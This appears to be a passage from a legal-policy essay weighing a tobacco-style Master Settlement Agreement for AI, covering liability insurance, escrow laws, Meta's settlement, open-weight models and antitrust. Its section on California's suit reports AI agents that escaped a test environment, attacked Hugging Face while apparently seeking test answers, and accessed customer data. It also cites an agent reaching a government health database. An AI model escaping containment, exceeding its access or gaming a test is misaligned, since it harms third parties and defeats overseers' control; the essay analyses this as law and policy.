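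Compulsory insurance would add money from outside the company and turn an uncertain future loss into a premium the company has to pay now. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version based on nuclear power, with strict liability up to a cap and mandatory cover. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers inspect power plants, and defends the cap as a way to keep premiums affordable. Weil objects that developers should bear the extreme risks too, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

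Insurance can also make companies less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe what the insured party does, and to weaken care when they cannot. An insurer can more easily check whether a test network has an internet connection than whether a model has dangerous aims. Companies may also be unable to buy enough cover. According to the complaint that several nonprofits filed against AI companies in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that month that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

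Weil and Arnold (2025) add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance works only if companies can be held liable, since a company that cannot lose in court has nothing to insure. This makes it dangerous to copy the MSA clause in which the states gave up future claims over the costs of smoking, including unforeseen ones. The states could roughly predict those costs because they knew the product. A state that signed a similar release in a chatbot settlement could give up claims over systems that do not exist yet, and the company's share of the state's later costs would fall from *A*/*H* to zero. A safer release would cover only named incidents and the models involved in them.

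### The MSA looked forward too

The MSA addressed future harm as well as past harm, because it restricted marketing and its payments raised the price of cigarettes. The higher price probably prevented more harm than the marketing restrictions did. Berman reports that the industry's marketing spending rose after the agreement, and cites research by Sloan and Chepke that found the agreement had no effect on the trend in youth smoking except through prices. Raising the price of AI would be a crude way to prevent harm, for the same reasons that a charge on every query is unattractive.

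The MSA could have paid for much more prevention, but it mentioned funding public health only in its non-binding introductory clauses. Ohio tried harder than most states to set money aside for prevention. In 2000 its legislature created a foundation outside the state treasury and scheduled $1.26 billion for it through 2012. The foundation received the first payment, about $330 million, but the legislature diverted nearly all the rest. In 2007 Ohio sold its future MSA payments for $5 billion, which it spent mostly on tax cuts and school construction. A year later the governor and legislative leaders demanded $230 million of the foundation's remaining $270 million, and when the foundation refused, the legislature abolished it.

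The programme seemed to be working. Smoking fell quickly while it ran, and Ohio's adult smoking rate dropped by 24.4% between 2002 and 2008, one of the steepest declines in the country. Berman's account suggests that good results and a separate bank account do little to protect a programme's funding during a budget shortfall. An AI settlement meant to pay for safety research would need binding terms that require the money to be spent on it, and would preferably keep the money where the legislature can't redirect it.

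### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 directly seek to prevent harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack, in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from these models for testing, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

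Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. The damage was small, but California alleges a pattern. The state says OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents, then admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

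California relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Under the first, it must prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Proving deception is probably simplest, since the state can compare OpenAI's assurances about secure testing with the company's internal records. For public nuisance, the state must explain which public right OpenAI interfered with when the main victim was one company. To justify a continuing order, it must also persuade the judge that the danger persists.

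OpenAI's reply bears mostly on that last point. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the new safeguards work, a judge may see less need for an injunction. The complaint about being singled out is weaker, because a problem known to every lab is foreseeable, and foreseeability is central to California's case.

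The penalties alone would do little. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation per entity for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example by counting misled customers, but the penalty for each violation would not depend on how much worse the incident could have been. California's request for abatement and an injunction therefore matters far more than the fines.

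### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which lists the Irreplaceable Education Fund as first plaintiff, cites incidents such as an agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25%.

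The nonprofits have more to prove than California does. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the companies' products. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023 for an organisation that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits must then show that building frontier models is itself unlawful or unfair, and that only a halt would protect the public.

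The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but much weaker evidence of its size, because Amodei's 25% is a personal judgment rather than a measurement. Judges usually issue an injunction only if injury is likely and fairly imminent, and here they would also have to weigh the medical, scientific and other benefits that a halt would delay. A judge could accept that the danger is serious and still order something narrower than a halt, such as better containment of tests.

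Judges may also doubt that they should decide these questions. AI Frontiers argued in June 2025 that courts and state attorneys general lack the technical knowledge to set rules for AI, and that Congress should act instead. This is a modest obstacle for California, because a judge can appoint an expert to monitor a company's test environment. It is a much larger one for the nonprofits, which are asking a single trial court to decide whether an industry may continue its main research.

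The Oklahoma Supreme Court showed similar reluctance in November 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that public nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The company had no control over its pills once it had sold them, and the judges thought the legislature should make policy on opioids. The ruling does not bind California, where an appeals court upheld nuisance liability in the lead paint case. Its reasoning also fits Florida's claims about what people did after using ChatGPT better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the agents in that attack itself, on its own systems.

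The day after the nonprofits filed, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had responded in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still making his case in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither case had a reported ruling by early December.

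## The number and international spread of AI developers

If California wins its case over the Hugging Face attack, the court's order will bind only OpenAI. A rival that skipped the precautions required by the order could work faster and more cheaply. Cigarette makers had a similar problem in 1998, because a company that raised its prices to pay the states would lose customers to companies that had not signed the MSA. Its payment formula dealt with this problem, but the states and the companies still argue about how to apply the formula.

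### Cigarette makers outside the deal

More than 45 cigarette makers eventually joined the MSA, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The states passed escrow laws for those that stayed out. A bill described in Alaska Legislature records required each manufacturer to join the MSA or pay a set amount into escrow for every unit it sold in the state. The company still owned the money but could not spend it. According to Viscusi and Hersch, it might get the money back after 25 years if it could show it had done nothing wrong.

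Companies outside the settlement had to set aside as much per pack as the signatories paid, which Viscusi and Hersch call a "competitive shield" for the signatories. The requirement also applied to companies that could not have taken part in the alleged deception because they did not exist at the time.

The states passed these laws to avoid cuts to their payments under the non-participating manufacturer adjustment. In the text published by the Idaho Attorney General, the calculation starts with the signatories' combined market share in 1997 and subtracts two percentage points as a buffer. Any shortfall below that level counts as a loss, and each point of loss cuts the payments by 3%. If the signatories' share fell from 99.6% to 92%, the cut would be:

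(99.6 − 2 − 92) × 3 = 5.6 × 3 = 16.8%

A state expecting $100 million would receive $83.2 million. The multiplier of three applies until the loss reaches 16⅔ points and the cut reaches 50%. Each further point of loss increases the cut by about 0.6 percentage points in this example, so the payments would reach zero only if the signatories sold nothing. Sales that moved to a company that had joined the MSA did not count as a loss, so states had a reason to persuade other companies to join.

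The cut applies only if an economic consulting firm finds that the MSA was a significant factor in the lost sales and the signatories shipped no more cigarettes than in 1997. A state is exempt if it had an escrow law and enforced it diligently all year.

The exemption puts pressure on every other state, because states without it must absorb the exempt states' share of the cut. If the cut is 16.8% and the exempt states are entitled to half the money, the remaining states would lose 33.6%. If the exempt states were entitled to 90% of the money, the formula would give the rest a cut of 168%, and they would lose their whole payment for the year. According to a decision published by the New York State Courts, the adjustment can eliminate a state's annual payment. Few legislatures would risk losing a year's payment to protect a discount cigarette maker.

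Even so, outsiders and smaller companies gained market share. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* describes a steady fall in the four largest companies' sales and market share. This loss could also reduce funding for prevention. According to a copy of the MSA from R.J. Reynolds, one of the four, these companies would owe the new anti-smoking foundation a further $300 million a year from 2004, but only while the signatories held at least 99.05% of the market.

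The word "diligently" led to long disputes. In September 2013, arbitrators decided that six states, including Maryland, had not diligently enforced their escrow laws in 2003. Maryland more recently went to court over a different kind of deduction. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland announced on November 2, 2026, in *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds*, that a Baltimore judge had barred the companies from reducing their MSA payments to cover what they might owe the city of Baltimore in a separate environmental lawsuit.

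The arrangement also gave states a stake in the companies' survival. Many states had borrowed against their future MSA payments by selling bonds. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a class action, the company had to post a $12 billion appeal bond, which threatened its April 2003 payment to the states. Viscusi and Hersch report that the states' tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value and California cancelled a bond sale. If a state depended on payments from AI companies, another plaintiff's lawsuit against them could threaten those payments in the same way.

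### Meta and its rivals

The closest test of this design in technology is the settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached with state attorneys general on August 26, 2026. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the states accused Meta of using features that encouraged children and teenagers to overuse its platforms. Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) ranks it as the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco deals.

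Meta's settlement with the states is a consent judgment, which a judge signs and can enforce. According to PPC Land, Meta owes the states about $1.17 billion a year for ten years, and another $502 million a year if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent duties. The total is $17.1 billion, including $459 million for older privacy claims and about $5 billion that depends on those companies accepting the duties.

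A rival can meet the condition by signing a binding agreement, coming under an equivalent law, or voluntarily adopting the rules and passing an independent audit. It must also accept age checks at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of outside audits. Meta keeps the money unless all three rivals do this within ten years. Meta (2026) described the condition differently to its investors, naming only YouTube and TikTok and saying that each would have to adopt the limits and pay a sum matching the withheld money.

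Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The MSA comes close, because under both arrangements a state has more money once the competitors are bound. The MSA threatened states with a loss if they failed to burden the signatories' competitors, whereas Meta offers them a gain if they succeed. The more important difference is that the tobacco states had to pass escrow laws, which legislators could debate in public, while states can earn Meta's money through further private settlements. Keller objects that such deals leave users no real chance to challenge them and may get around the First Amendment.

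The Meta settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Keller reports that Texas settled separately for $1 billion. New Mexico stayed out after winning a series of cases against Meta, including a $25 billion judgment over data privacy. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts." Florida is also suing OpenAI, so at least one likely party to any national AI settlement has shown that it is willing to hold out. A few holdouts would not necessarily prevent such a settlement, since four states also settled separately with the tobacco companies.

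Meta's rivals have been slower to join than the states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) that the states would not be satisfied until they had dealt with "the entire industry." Two days after the settlement, *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026) reported that none of those three companies had said whether they would match it. TikTok settled about a month later, but only with Alabama. It will pay the state $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

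Keller considers TikTok's promises weaker than Meta's. According to PPC Land, a clause requires Meta's duties to be adjusted to match if the states give a rival softer terms. The clause was meant to raise every company to Meta's standard, but it could weaken the whole scheme by reducing Meta's duties to TikTok's level.

The payments may also be too small to change much. PPC Land calculates that Meta's guaranteed payments are less than 0.5% of its annual revenue. The conditional payments add about 0.2%. They matter more to the states, which Keller estimates would receive an average of $333 million each with them, instead of $235 million.

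### How many companies a settlement would need

The number of AI developers is a weaker objection to an MSA for AI than it looks. A few US companies, mainly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models, and the nonprofits that want to halt frontier development needed to name only five defendants. The tobacco MSA has more signatories than that, at 45. Thousands of businesses build products on these companies' models, but the MSA did not need to bind every shop that sold cigarettes either.

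A better objection is that AI can escape a settlement's controls in a way that cigarettes could not. Cigarettes made by companies outside the MSA still passed through distributors and shops, so a state could count them, demand an escrow payment for each one and stop distributors from handling brands that had not complied. Anyone can copy an open-weight model without buying it, and its developer may never know how many copies exist. That leaves no sale to tax and no market share to use in a formula like the MSA's. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

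The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. If the gap is six months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the faster of the two rates METR has measured, the closed models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). Although that is a large lead for a customer choosing a product, it gives a regulator only six months. If a settlement stopped US companies from releasing a dangerous capability, people could download an open-weight model with that capability six months later, unless its developer had also held it back.

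How much it matters that a settlement leaves out some developers depends on the harm. A settlement that requires age checks and better responses to suicidal teenagers can achieve most of its benefit by covering the few chatbots that most teenagers use. If it covered 92% of the market, it could prevent roughly 92% of the harm. A small number of teenagers running open-weight models at home would reduce the benefit only slightly, just as the MSA still reached most smokers when some bought other brands. The same coverage might do very little to prevent a biological attack, because one person with one unrestricted model might be enough to carry it out.

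A state could still exert some control over open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through companies that host them on rented servers. These hosts are AI's closest equivalent to cigarette distributors, and a state could require them to keep safeguards. But smaller models run on ordinary computers, and a determined attacker could rent servers abroad.

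A state could also try to copy the escrow laws and charge developers that refused to join a settlement. The fairness problem that Viscusi and Hersch identified would be worse for AI, because a university that released a model for free would have no revenue from it, whereas a discount cigarette maker had revenue from each pack. Such a charge could drive out small developers and leave the market to the companies whose conduct had prompted the settlement.

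### Harm that crosses borders

Cigarettes mostly harm people where they are smoked, so the MSA could work in the United States without other countries' cooperation, and those countries could deal with the problem in their own time. British Columbia first sued the industry in 1998, the year of the MSA, after passing a law to help recover its health costs. An Ontario court did not approve Canada's national settlement until March 2025, when three companies agreed to pay C$32.5 billion to the provinces, territories and smokers. The delay was bad for Canadians but did not increase smoking in the United States.

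The international rules also came separately, through the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which countries adopted in 2003 and which took effect in 2005. It commits its more than 180 members to measures such as health warnings, advertising restrictions and higher tobacco taxes. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it, and US smoking rates still continued to fall.

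AI's harms are less confined to individual countries than tobacco's. The nonprofits' complaint already cites an agent's access to an Australian government health database. A model that helped someone make a dangerous pathogen could cause deaths in every country, including those with strict AI laws. If a developer in China or France caused such a disaster, a settlement between American states and American companies would have done nothing to prevent it, and the victims could not collect compensation under it.

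An American state can sue a foreign company that does business with its residents. But if the company has few assets in the United States, the state may have trouble collecting, because it would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Missouri's suit against China over the pandemic illustrates the difficulty. In March 2025 a federal judge awarded the state about $24 billion for China's hoarding of protective equipment, but China, which had not defended the case, rejected the judgment. A private AI company would be an easier target than a government, but only if it had property or customers it did not want to lose.

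Many foreign developers want American customers, which gives states some influence. A court could order a company to meet certain safety standards or stop serving the state's residents. States could also make demands of the American cloud companies that host foreign models. The federal government controls exports of advanced chips, which are often mentioned as another source of leverage because Chinese developers want American designs. A group of state attorneys general therefore could not offer chips in a settlement or threaten to withhold them. The leverage from chips is a much better argument for national or international rules than for an MSA.

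The concentration of frontier developers in the United States has one advantage. The MSA's advertising limits applied only in the United States, so cigarette companies could keep using billboards in other countries that allowed them. An AI settlement that required better containment during testing would also protect people abroad, because it would make attacks less likely wherever the potential victims lived. As long as American companies build the most capable models, a few states could reduce a risk to the whole world. That protection would shrink as foreign developers caught up, and strict limits on American companies could help them do so.

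### When cooperation becomes a cartel

A settlement that binds a whole industry can closely resemble a cartel. Under the MSA, competing companies accepted similar costs, passed them on to customers and limited how they advertised. The escrow laws stopped companies outside the settlement from charging much less. If the four largest cigarette makers had agreed to all this on their own, they would have struggled to defend it under antitrust law. Viscusi and Hersch warn that the MSA's payments and marketing limits may have reduced competition, even though their stated purpose was to reduce smoking.

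The states' involvement gave the settlement two possible defenses against antitrust claims. Antitrust law generally does not apply to restrictions that a state imposes, if the state has a clear policy and actively supervises any private companies that carry it out. Companies are also generally immune for asking the government to act, even if they want the action to hurt their competitors. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court found that a cigarette wholesaler had described a plausible antitrust violation, and that the states did not supervise the companies' prices closely enough for the first defense to apply. The companies still won, because the court treated negotiating a settlement with the states as petitioning the government.

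AI companies that agree on safety measures without a government's involvement have no such protection. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported in September, that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim this may have harmed the companies' paying subscribers. They will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, since each is free to slow down for its own reasons, including after seeing a competitor do so.

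A concern for safety may not excuse an agreement between AI companies under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this was an argument against competition itself, an argument only Congress could accept. AI companies could distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed on specific precautions, such as how to isolate a test system, and still competed on everything else. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models would be much harder to defend.

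This gives companies that want to slow down together a reason to prefer a settlement with the states. It also gives the states a reason to be careful, because a developer could use safety terms to burden smaller competitors, as the tobacco companies did with the escrow laws. A state could reduce both problems by writing the safety requirements itself, supervising them and leaving prices alone.

The same four companies are defendants in the nonprofits' suit, so they face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for refusing to stop. Stopping might be a conspiracy if the companies agreed to it among themselves, but not if a judge ordered each of them to stop after a trial.
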